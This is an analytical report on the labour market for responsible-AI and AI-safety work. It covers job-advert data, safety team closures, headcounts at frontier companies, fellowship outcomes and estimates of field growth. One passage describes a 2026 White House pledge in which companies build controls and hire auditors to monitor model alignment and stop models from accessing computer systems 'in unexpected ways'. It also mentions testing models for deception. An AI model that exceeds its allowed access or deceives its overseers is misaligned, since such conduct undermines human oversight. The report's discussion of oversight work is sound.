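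Indeed's breakdown by occupation fits this explanation. Between April 2024 and March 2025, 3.5% of American adverts for legal jobs involving AI mentioned responsible AI, as did 2.3% in banking and finance and 1.7% in education. The shares were lower for technology jobs, but these may still offer more openings because there are so many of them. For example, if employers advertised 1,000 AI jobs in law and 50,000 in software, 3.5% of the legal jobs would be 35, and 0.5% of the software jobs would be 250.

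### How a 2026 figure went wrong

The most widely repeated figure for 2025 is a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a web summary of the AI Index chapter, says that "AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) cited the figure as evidence that the profession was maturing rapidly. It was written for members of the IAPP, the professional body that sells the AIGP certificate.

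The chapter reports a McKinsey survey that asked companies which part of the business was mainly responsible for AI governance. In 2025, 17% named dedicated AI governance roles, up from 14% in 2024. The 17% is therefore a share of companies, not a growth rate. That share rose by three percentage points, or about a fifth.

The figure also counts companies rather than staff, so a company that puts one AI governance manager in charge counts the same as one with a team of 50. The share of companies that gave the main responsibility to their risk and compliance department rose by more, from 13% to 19%. Many companies are therefore adding AI to the duties of an existing department, which may need training more than new staff.

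Other answers in the survey are stronger evidence of growing demand. The share of companies with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share naming gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle rose from 51% to 59%. Of the largest companies (revenue of $30 billion or more), 41% planned to invest at least $25 million in responsible AI. That money also covers software and legal advice, so it may pay for fewer people than it seems to.

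The number of AI jobs as a whole has grown quickly. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5% of American job adverts now mention AI skills, a share 55% higher than a year earlier. If responsible AI kept its share of these adverts and employers posted the same number of adverts overall, responsible AI adverts would also have grown by about 55%. Part of the increase could come from changes in what Lightcast counts as an AI skill, since Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* notes that Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year.

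### What employers may really be offering

A count of adverts doesn't show whether the person hired will have any influence. In *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, Donig looked more closely at 847 adverts for jobs in AI ethics, responsible AI and AI safety, collected over one month from LinkedIn, Indeed and All Tech Is Human's job board.

She describes three kinds of job. "Compliance translators" help engineers and lawyers apply regulations, and typically earn $120,000 to $180,000. "Technical guardians" test models and build safeguards, for $140,000 to $220,000 or more. The third kind has titles such as "AI ethics lead" and usually pays $85,000 to $120,000, but may be what insiders call "ethics theater", in which the employee writes guidelines that engineers can ignore.

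Donig advises applicants to be wary of jobs that report to the marketing department, have no budget, or emphasize the company's reputation over changing its products. She regards a manager in engineering or product development as a good sign, along with examples of products that the company changed for ethical reasons. Applicants can ask about these things at an interview, using questions that are hard to answer vaguely, such as when the team last delayed a release.

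One of her warning signs, an ethics job that doesn't require technical skills, is less reliable, because most of the managers in Rismani and Moon's study came from non-technical fields. Authority over a release probably matters more than technical skills.

Donig doesn't give the number of adverts of each kind, so her article can't show how common ethics theatre is. She also doesn't say whether she removed jobs that appeared on more than one site. One month of adverts can't show a trend, and All Tech Is Human's job board presumably attracts employers who already take the subject seriously.

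### The view from jobseekers

Applicants' experience suggests that a suitable job is hard to find even when many jobs are advertised. All Tech Is Human's *Decoding the Responsible Tech Job Market* draws on 200 survey responses from the organisation's talent pool of people interested in such jobs. Many respondents were changing careers, from fields such as law, public policy, academia and social science. Overall, respondents complained more about finding relevant jobs and getting noticed than about pay.

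Some respondents blamed software that rejects people for having the wrong job titles. It might reject a policy adviser who has spent years assessing risks and negotiating with regulators if her CV doesn't mention "AI governance". Respondents outside the United States, Britain and Ireland were frustrated that so many employers required them to live in one of those countries. They were also sceptical of courses that don't lead to a job.

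Respondents also raised "ghost jobs", adverts for posts that nobody is trying to fill. A company may leave an old advert online by accident, or keep one up to collect CVs. All Tech Is Human didn't measure how common this is. If one in five of Donig's 847 adverts were ghost jobs, about 680 real vacancies would remain. A steady proportion of ghost jobs would inflate every year's total without affecting the trend, but if the proportion has grown, some of the apparent increase in demand isn't real.

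The survey shows what frustrates people who are still looking for work, since those who found a job quickly had less reason to be in the talent pool. All Tech Is Human gives no percentages for most of its findings. It also partners with Highspring, a company that matches candidates with employers, so it benefits from the finding that jobseekers most want personalised job matching. Still, MATS and BlueDot also heard from the AI safety community that employers struggle to hire while applicants struggle to enter the field.

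### When companies closed their teams

Job adverts show what employers say they want when they are hiring, but several companies later cut responsible AI jobs. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. In early 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to about seven, but kept a separate office for responsible AI policy. Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

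These cuts came at about the same time as the share of AI adverts asking for ethics skills reached 10%. The teams employed dozens of people, while the adverts numbered in the tens of thousands, so the share could rise despite the cuts. The cuts still matter more than their size suggests, because a specialist team can set standards that hundreds of other employees follow. A data scientist at an insurer who knows some privacy law can't replace such a team. But the work doesn't always stop when a team closes. Meta argued that its staff would be more useful closer to the products. That can work if they keep their old duties, but the product managers who now direct them may put deadlines first.

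AI safety teams also lost people. In May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. By that August, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Many of them resigned, so their departures don't show that OpenAI wanted fewer safety researchers.

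Departures have continued. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page letter about his worries for the world. Their reasons varied, and four resignations are too few to establish a trend. But losing a senior researcher hurts a field where so few people can supervise others.

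Turnover of this kind also inflates the number of job adverts. If a team of 20 loses eight people a year and replaces them all, it posts eight adverts and doesn't grow. A rise in adverts could therefore mean employers are creating new jobs, or that people are leaving existing ones faster.

### A count of safety staff

Counting current staff avoids this problem, but companies rarely publish the figures. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made "a rough estimate" of how many people work on AI safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed.

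Individual companies differ widely from the average. Mentat reports that OpenAI had around 200 safety staff and xAI had two or three. If those figures are right and belong to the same total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170.

Nobody can check the total without knowing what Olson counted as a safety job. Researchers who study whether a model is deceptive presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether she included staff who remove abusive content, write policy or protect the company from hackers. It is also hard to count people who spend only part of their time on safety. If 500 engineers each spent a fifth of their time on it, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the share from 3.4% to 4.3%.

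The share is also a poor guide to whether a company takes safety seriously. The total includes everyone from lawyers to sales staff, so if a company hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share can fall even if its safety team grows. Three days after the column appeared, there were reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by nearly half without anyone losing a job. The smaller share would still matter, though, because those 200 people would probably have more products to test.

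Olson's tally is a single estimate from March 2026, so it can't show whether the teams have grown. Someone would have to repeat the count using the same definition. The companies could make this easy by publishing each year how many people spend at least half their time on safety.

### Six companies promise to hire auditors

A recent commitment could create more jobs. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the companies will announce by then how they plan to introduce internal controls to monitor the alignment of models and stop them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

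The companies committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance. These promises build on a September accord that set no dates. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

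Four weeks is too short to recruit a team through job adverts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have safety staff, and can meet the deadline by giving an existing group a new name or new duties. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may have to do more if xAI's safety team is as small as Mentat reports. New demand would first appear in job adverts early in 2027.

The work would mostly suit people from the AI safety community. Checking whether a model accesses systems it shouldn't requires people who can design evaluations, understand computer security and read records of an AI agent's actions. Fairness specialists may gain little, because the reported commitments don't require companies to test whether their models treat men and women equally.

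The number of jobs could be modest. If each company added ten people to its internal team and each outside audit needed another ten, that would make 120 jobs. This is nearly a third of Olson's tally but barely a tenth of the responsible AI adverts that Bittle's figures imply for 2023. The total would be lower if one firm audited several of the companies with the same staff.

Many of these posts would also need experienced people, who are already scarce. When a senior evaluator leaves a nonprofit for an audit firm, the nonprofit is left with a vacancy. Junior researchers benefit only if the nonprofit can replace the evaluator, or if the audit firm takes on trainees, as accounting firms do. Bittle found that PricewaterhouseCoopers and Deloitte, two of the largest accounting firms, were among the employers that advertised most for ethical AI skills in 2023. Both have trained large numbers of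 graduates in financial auditing and could do the same in AI auditing.

Demand for AI auditors will depend on repeat business. Financial auditing supports a large profession because the law makes many companies have their accounts checked every year. An AI company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose not to hire one again. An audit firm with a one-year contract has good reason to borrow staff from its other teams, and would need a longer commitment to justify training new ones.

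## Do fellows stay in the field because of their fellowship?

About four in five alumni of AI safety fellowships still seem to work in the field, but nobody has shown how many are there because of their fellowship. Fellows who were chosen over thousands of other applicants are keen and capable, and many would probably have entered the field anyway. The evidence comes almost entirely from AI safety, because public-interest fellowships publish little about their alumni's careers.

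### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said they worked on AI alignment or control, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. An independent researcher may have a generous grant or be living on savings while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and found short-term grants too stressful. MATS's *We build the field of AI safety* now advertises a residency for senior researchers, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months and could give a few independent researchers a steadier income.

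Only 46% of alumni answered the survey. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni. MATS had confirmed that about 56 of the respondents (78%) worked on alignment. The share among all alumni was therefore between 36%, if none of the 85 non-respondents worked on alignment, and 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who had left the field had less reason to reply, so the true share was probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, it was 57%.

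MATS could narrow this range by looking up where its alumni work. It told a reader that it was already doing this for each of them and would publish the results separately.

### A steady 80%

When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it had trained 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By late 2026 it had more than 700 alumni and put the share at 79%. MATS doesn't explain how it calculated either figure or how many alumni it failed to trace.

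When a programme is growing, the share of its alumni who work in the field can hold steady even as earlier fellows leave, because new alumni make up for them. More than 250 of the 700 alumni were added within about a year. If 95% of these recent fellows are still in the field, an overall share of 79% would mean that only 70% of the earlier ones are. About three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension, and MATS doesn't say whether it counts them as working in AI safety. It would be more useful to know how many people from each cohort were still in the field one, two and three years later.

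Other programmes publish even less. Only two of the 17 that Thomas-Walters reviewed gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs, another research programme, claims that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Talos gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations.

### Tracing 647 fellows on LinkedIn

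Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. About 80% appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them in nonprofits.

Clay warns that the 80% is a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging for himself, without a formal definition, whether each person's job counted. Some readers were surprised that the share was so high. His dataset also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimates is between a third and a half of all alumni. Even if it covers half, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the rest do. The dataset may underrepresent people who left the field, because someone who has moved to a bank may not bother to list a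 three-month fellowship that someone applying for safety jobs would almost certainly include.

| Source | People covered | Share in the field | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 78% | More than half didn't reply |
| MATS, late 2026 | Unclear, from 700+ alumni | 79% | No published method |
| Clay | 647 profiles, nine fellowships | About 80% | LinkedIn users only, informal judgement |
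| Talos | 83 alumni | 70% | Published in a donation appeal |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% | Published in recruitment posts |

The agreement between MATS and Clay offers limited reassurance because a third of Clay's profiles belong to MATS fellows, and both methods are likely to miss people who left the field and lost touch with it.

Clay's data are more useful for tracking moves between fellowships. He found that 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one; 12.4% had done another beforehand and 11.1% did another afterwards. The true figures may be higher, since people are less likely to list less competitive programmes. Only 6.9% of MATS fellows went on to another fellowship, compared with 20.2% of ERA fellows, so ERA may be an earlier step than its reputation suggests.

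One fellow in nine does another fellowship, which Clay thinks is inefficient because none of the nine programmes is designed to be much more advanced than the others. A reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers rather than three. That is reasonable if the second fellowship leads to a job. But people on a second fellowship count as working in AI safety even if no employer has offered them a job, so a high retention figure could partly reflect people who can't find one.

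### How many fellows does Anthropic hire?

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It doesn't give a separate figure for the first cohort, which it planned as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. At that size, a hiring rate of 40% would have meant only four to six hires.

Anthropic also said in its advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had received job offers. Another of its adverts gives a range of 25% to 50%. These figures are compatible, because some people turn offers down and the rate may vary between cohorts, but they don't show whether a fellow's chances are improving.

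A hiring rate above 35% is impressive for a four-month programme. But Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in a permanent job there, and it might have hired some of them without the fellowship. The fellowship probably made the most difference to people the company would not otherwise have interviewed, such as a physicist with no machine learning experience.

### Does a job at a frontier AI company count?

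Some people in AI safety don't regard a job at a frontier AI company as a success. Their clearest objection is to capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. Three alumni of the first four MATS programmes told MATS they did such work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, and another combined pretraining with alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so even capabilities work can be hard to separate from safety work.

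MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4%, or one person in 72. The first figure included two people who finished the programme too late to be covered by the survey, and two who replied after MATS had compiled its statistics. Counting those two late replies would give three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that misleading because it had left out other late replies.

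Clay roughly estimates that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, or about 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. One reader asked which companies they had joined and what they did there, since a lawyer and an engineer who trains models have very different effects.

The dispute affects many more people if safety staff at these companies don't count either. MATS generally included them in its 49%, and every fellow in Anthropic's 35% is one of them. One reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 essay by a Coefficient Giving staff member, hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for AI companies and called that "a plus not a minus". People often worry that safety researchers make a company's models easier to sell and improve its reputation. But these researchers can also test models that outsiders can't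 see, and models need that testing before release.

Defenders of fellowships also argue that each recruit matters more to safety because it is a much smaller field than capabilities. If 2,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities, a programme that sends 80 people into safety and five into capabilities increases the safety workforce by 4% and the capabilities workforce by 0.025%. This is a good argument if harm increases in proportion to headcount, but it may not. One excellent engineer could speed up a company's next model by more than her share of the staff suggests.

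Programmes can't settle this disagreement, but they could let readers apply their own definition of success by counting four groups separately: safety staff at frontier companies, other staff at those companies, people employed elsewhere in AI safety, and independent researchers.

### What the fellowship itself adds

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows stay in AI safety, but 50 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway. The programme added 30 people. A more selective programme might keep 90 of 100 fellows but add only ten people, because 80 of the 90 would have entered anyway.

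The distinction also changes the cost per person. At $60,000 each, about the maximum for a technical place at MATS, 100 places cost $6 million. In the first programme, that works out to $75,000 for each person who stays in the field, but $200,000 for each person who stays because of the fellowship.

Even the 30 may be too high. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers would have filled 20 of the 30 posts just as well without the fellowship, it has changed who works in AI safety but increased the field's capacity by only ten people. This is a serious problem when hundreds of people apply for one junior post. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this question. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where it had helped an organisation hire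 someone the organisation had not been considering.

Fellows who found organisations are different because they create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn developed his research plans and met early colleagues at MATS before he started Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If he is right, MATS can take some credit for everyone Apollo employs who would otherwise have worked outside the field. The founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, says something similar to Timaeus would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

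Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argued in reply to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, including people who would have arrived eventually. In the first example above, if the 50 people who would have entered anyway each start six months sooner, the field gains 25 years of work. If the 30 others stay for five years each, it gains 150 years. Speed matters more to someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years, because later work may then come too late.

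### What alumni say helped them

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni about how it had helped them. Of these, 32 said that it had increased their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had got a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common single answer. MATS concludes that alumni mentioned skills less often than contacts and credentials, but this is true only if CVs, connections and references are counted together.

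It matters whether a fellowship helps more by teaching skills or by providing references. A fellow who learns to design better experiments can do work she couldn't do before, but a reference might only move her ahead of another applicant who would have done the job equally well. References still have some value, because they save employers time.

The 2024 survey gave a similar impression. Among respondents, 82% rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Most alumni who had got past the first round of a job application said MATS had helped in some way, but 8% said it had not. One person left feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved, and a proper estimate of the programme's impact would have to subtract such cases.

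Alumni can only guess what would have happened without their fellowship. MATS reported that for 78% of survey respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it groups someone who thinks there was a 20% chance of missing out with someone who thinks there was a 90% chance. MATS treats its 2025 survey as an upper bound on its impact, because successful alumni are more likely to respond. High satisfaction scores don't show what difference a fellowship made either, and Pivotal warns applicants that such scores are easy to game.

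In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked a broader group what had influenced their careers. The 329 respondents were working, or seemed likely to work, on catastrophic risks. 60% named at least one programme or organisation funded by Coefficient's team among their top four influences. University groups were the most common, named by 25%, while only six people named MATS. Many respondents had therefore become interested well before they were ready for a research fellowship. But the survey mostly reflects the years from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small. Coefficient also found some respondents through organisations it funds, and knowing that Coefficient was asking may have reminded respondents of those organisations.

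Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient grantmaker, thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance without his GovAI fellowship and a career grant, but says they made him useful much sooner. A survey that recorded only where he works now would count him as a success for GovAI.

Thomas-Walters finds another answer from the 2024 survey more revealing: 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without any stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring its own skill at choosing people. She has a point, but a graduate motivated enough to join without a stipend may still need a mentor to show her how to choose a research question.

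### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, as Thomas-Walters suggests, is the best method available. For example, a programme could admit everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, then check what all its applicants are doing 18 months later.

| Application score | Admitted? | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 40% |
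| 65–69 | No | 45% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 70% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 75% |

The share rises by five percentage points from one band to the next, except at the cut-off, where it jumps by 25. Higher scorers would have done slightly better anyway, which accounts for about five of those points. The other 20 are the estimated effect of the fellowship on people near the cut-off. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. Thomas-Walters notes that economists and sociologists have used it to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

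Thomas-Walters argues that selectors can't reliably rank people with similar scores, citing one senior researcher's later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out best had first struck the senior researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

MATS has most of the data for such a study, but it would need to choose the right cut-off. Comparing people just above and just below the score needed to apply to individual mentors would reveal very little, because MATS found that mentors almost never ranked anyone who barely reached it. It would be better to compare the lowest-ranked people who received offers with the 63 on the waiting list, leaving out anyone who later got a place. With 63 people in each group, one cohort would be enough to detect a gap between 80% and 50%, but not between 80% and 70%.

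Some applicants who narrowly missed a place will have joined Pivotal, ERA or a later MATS cohort instead. The study would then compare MATS with applicants' next-best options, which would help a donor choose between programmes but would be weaker evidence of whether fellowships work at all. MATS would also need a legal basis for using applicants' data, such as consent, which it could request with a tick-box on its application form.

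Studying applicants who narrowly missed a place reveals little about the strongest fellows, as the ML4Good commenter objected, but those fellows are also the most likely to have succeeded without a fellowship. A donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more places mainly needs to know about people near the cut-off.

### Drawing lots

A lottery among equally qualified applicants would give a clearer answer, because only chance would decide who got in. Kidd objects that every cohort matters when powerful AI may be only a few years away, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. This is a strong argument against filling every place by lottery, but a much weaker one against filling only the last few that way.

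For example, 20 mentors in each cohort could each name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could draw lots between each pair. No mentor would have to take anyone they didn't want. With three cohorts a year, MATS would have 60 winners and 60 losers to compare after one year. MATS should tell applicants about the lottery in advance and publish its definition of success before it looks at the results, so that it can't pick the most flattering definition afterwards.

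Neither kind of study is available from any of the 17 programmes. The closest example Thomas-Walters found in effective altruism was a 2024 survey that compared changes among people who attended effective altruism conferences with changes among people who didn't. The survey could have used the conferences' admissions decisions to form a comparison group, but did not.

According to Kidd, Coefficient has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He thinks an outside evaluator would need deep knowledge of AI safety, and that people with it are hard to hire. He still supports creating an independent body to assess AI safety programmes as GiveWell assesses charities, and says he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest. Evaluators would need that expertise to judge whether a fellow's research reduced the risk of catastrophe, but much less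 of it to find out whether 63 people on a waiting list now work in AI safety.

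## Has the workforce outside government grown?

The AI safety workforce outside government has grown since 2022 and has probably at least doubled. The most detailed count implies that it had about 970 full-time staff in September 2025, but that figure leaves out many people at AI companies and universities. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of responsible AI practitioners.

### From 400 people to 1,100

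Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that 1,100 people worked on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His 2022 estimate was 400, including 300 in technical research. His figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) also estimated about 400 people, after raising an earlier estimate of 300. This somewhat supports the 2022 figure, although both estimates may draw on the same lists of organisations.

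For the 2025 count, McAleese searched for organisations online and estimated each one's staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published research. He calls each estimate "an intuitive guess". Where only some staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the share. He lists just five FTEs for Stanford HAI, for example.

### Why the growth rates disagree

An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, but the curves McAleese fitted to his data give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. The curves cover 2010 to 2025, including a decade when the field grew slowly, which explains part of the difference. The 30% is hard to interpret because McAleese fitted a straight line to the non-technical data. A line that adds 50 people a year would mean 50% growth in a field of 100 but 10% in a field of 500, so the 30% can only be an average.

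McAleese also counted more organisations in 2025 than in 2022, including some that already existed in 2022. GovAI, the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now all date from before 2020. Together they have 115 FTEs in his 2025 tables, more than the 100 he estimated for all non-technical work in 2022. They may have hired since 2022, but some of the apparent growth probably comes from adding existing organisations to the count.

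The fitted curves, by contrast, make growth look too slow because they inflate the early years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so he counted 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in every year from 2021 and 30 at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in McAleese's model. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and blamed the assumption of constant size.

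### Taking out government staff

McAleese's tables include four public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs, the European AI Office 50, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ten, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, one. Subtracting these 136 from his totals of 604 technical and roughly 500 non-technical staff leaves about 970 outside government.

The figure is approximate. The non-technical organisations in his published table add up to 489 FTEs, not 500, which would bring the total down to 957. Two Chinese organisations with another 15 FTEs may also have state backing.

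Excluding government staff lowers the growth rate as well as the total, because McAleese lists all four public bodies as founded in 2023 or 2024. Those bodies account for nearly a third of the 438 FTEs at organisations he lists as founded since 2022.

His tables also make it possible to test how much the growth rate depends on the assumption about past sizes.

| Basis for the 2022 figure | FTEs outside government, 2022 | FTEs outside government, 2025 | Growth per year |
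|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 400 | 970 | 34% |
| 2025 tables, if every organisation was already its present size | 680 | 957 | 12% |
| 2025 tables, if every organisation grew steadily from one person | 316 | 957 | 45% |

The 12% is almost certainly too low, since it assumes that organisations founded by 2022 haven't grown since. The 45% may be too high, because a new research centre often starts with a whole team. Growth of 25% to 35% a year would fit the evidence reasonably well, but the tables aren't enough to determine the rate. McAleese could improve them by looking up old team pages in a web archive and recording how many people each organisation had in 2022.

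McAleese also lists three technical groups that closed in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an alignment group at New York University, and MIRI's technical research team. They had 25 FTEs between them. MIRI still operates and appears in the non-technical table with five people working on advocacy. Some of the other researchers presumably moved to other organisations on the list, so a closure doesn't necessarily shrink the workforce.

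### Missing staff at AI companies

Several readers thought McAleese had counted too few people at frontier AI companies. He lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, including governance staff at the last two. One reader believed DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

McAleese replied that he had relied partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work. He accepted that he might have underestimated fast-growing companies. He added that many other employees may work on safety some of the time, which would increase the real total.

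Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies in March 2026, which suggests that the gap is large. McAleese counted 105 at three of them and doesn't list the fourth, xAI. Replacing his figure with hers would raise the total outside government from 970 to about 1,240. Most of the difference is at OpenAI, where she counted around 200 people and he counted 25. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in six months, so the two probably define a safety job differently.

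Other corrections raise some counts and lower others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's figure of ten. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre said that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on risks from the most advanced AI. McAleese had also entered Apart Research twice, which he corrected after a reader noticed.

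Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his figures for past years. The reader reasoned that if McAleese was still discovering people who had been in the field for years, the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than his current count. Applied to the 970, that would mean between about 1,450 and 1,940 people. McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed his assumption about their past sizes. The new assumption raises old figures without revealing any missing people, so the reader's estimate is probably too high. Still, the added organisations suggest that he hasn't found everyone.

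### Researchers outside safety organisations

McAleese agreed with one critic that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations. A professor who spends half her time on alignment and half on making models faster would not appear in his tables unless he listed her research group.

Conference papers suggest there are many such people. A language model sorted every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The number it classed as AI safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a verified connection to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 safety papers in 2026 whose full text was available.

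The number of papers is a poor measure of how many people work on safety. The classification includes work on making models robust against attack, and some researchers who do that work may not consider themselves safety researchers. One person can also write several papers a year, especially with help from AI. But even if each new author spent only a few weeks a year on safety, hundreds of them would add noticeably to the total.

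Governance research also seems to have grown. In 2022, McAleese found 45 people on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the increase could come from people who added the label without changing what they work on.

Chinese researchers may be another large omission. McAleese's technical list has only one Chinese group, a team of ten at Peking University. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Single months can be misleading, but ten people are unlikely to have written most of those papers. Many of China's research groups are in universities, where a search for AI safety organisations could easily miss them.

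### What has happened since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a full headcount for 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but that they were still unpublished. From his own knowledge of the field, Todd was confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people were working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). This is higher than McAleese's count, but Todd didn't explain who he would include.

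Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the number of researchers working in the field is growing by 25% a year, while applications to MATS are growing by 50% a year from prospective mentors and even faster from prospective fellows. At 25% a year, the September 2025 total of 970 people would have grown to about 1,210 a year later. Kidd's rate is close to the 26% a year that McAleese's two technical totals imply. But Kidd had shared data on AI safety organisations with McAleese, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

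METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of new AI models, is an example of a team that has grown slowly despite having money. It had 31 FTEs in McAleese's tables. By August 2026 it had 35 people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000, and its founder, Beth Barnes, said she wanted the team to be many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find enough suitable people. Growth of about 13% in nearly a year is well below Kidd's average, though other organisations may have grown much faster.

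The companies building AI have also been hiring. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30% to 40% a year, and Kidd says frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold annually. If a company doubles its staff in a year while the safety field grows by 25%, the number of safety workers per company employee falls by more than a third.

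Some people in AI safety don't want faster growth. A critic of Kidd's essay argued that a larger field attracts people who care more about money and status than about the problem, and that filtering them out gets harder as their numbers rise. Kidd replied that training programmes and funders can keep their standards high. Headcounts can't resolve this disagreement, because someone who makes an important discovery counts the same as someone whose work nobody uses.

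### More fellows than jobs

More people now seem to finish AI safety fellowships each year than work in the field. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in 2026, more than twice the field's workforce of 970.

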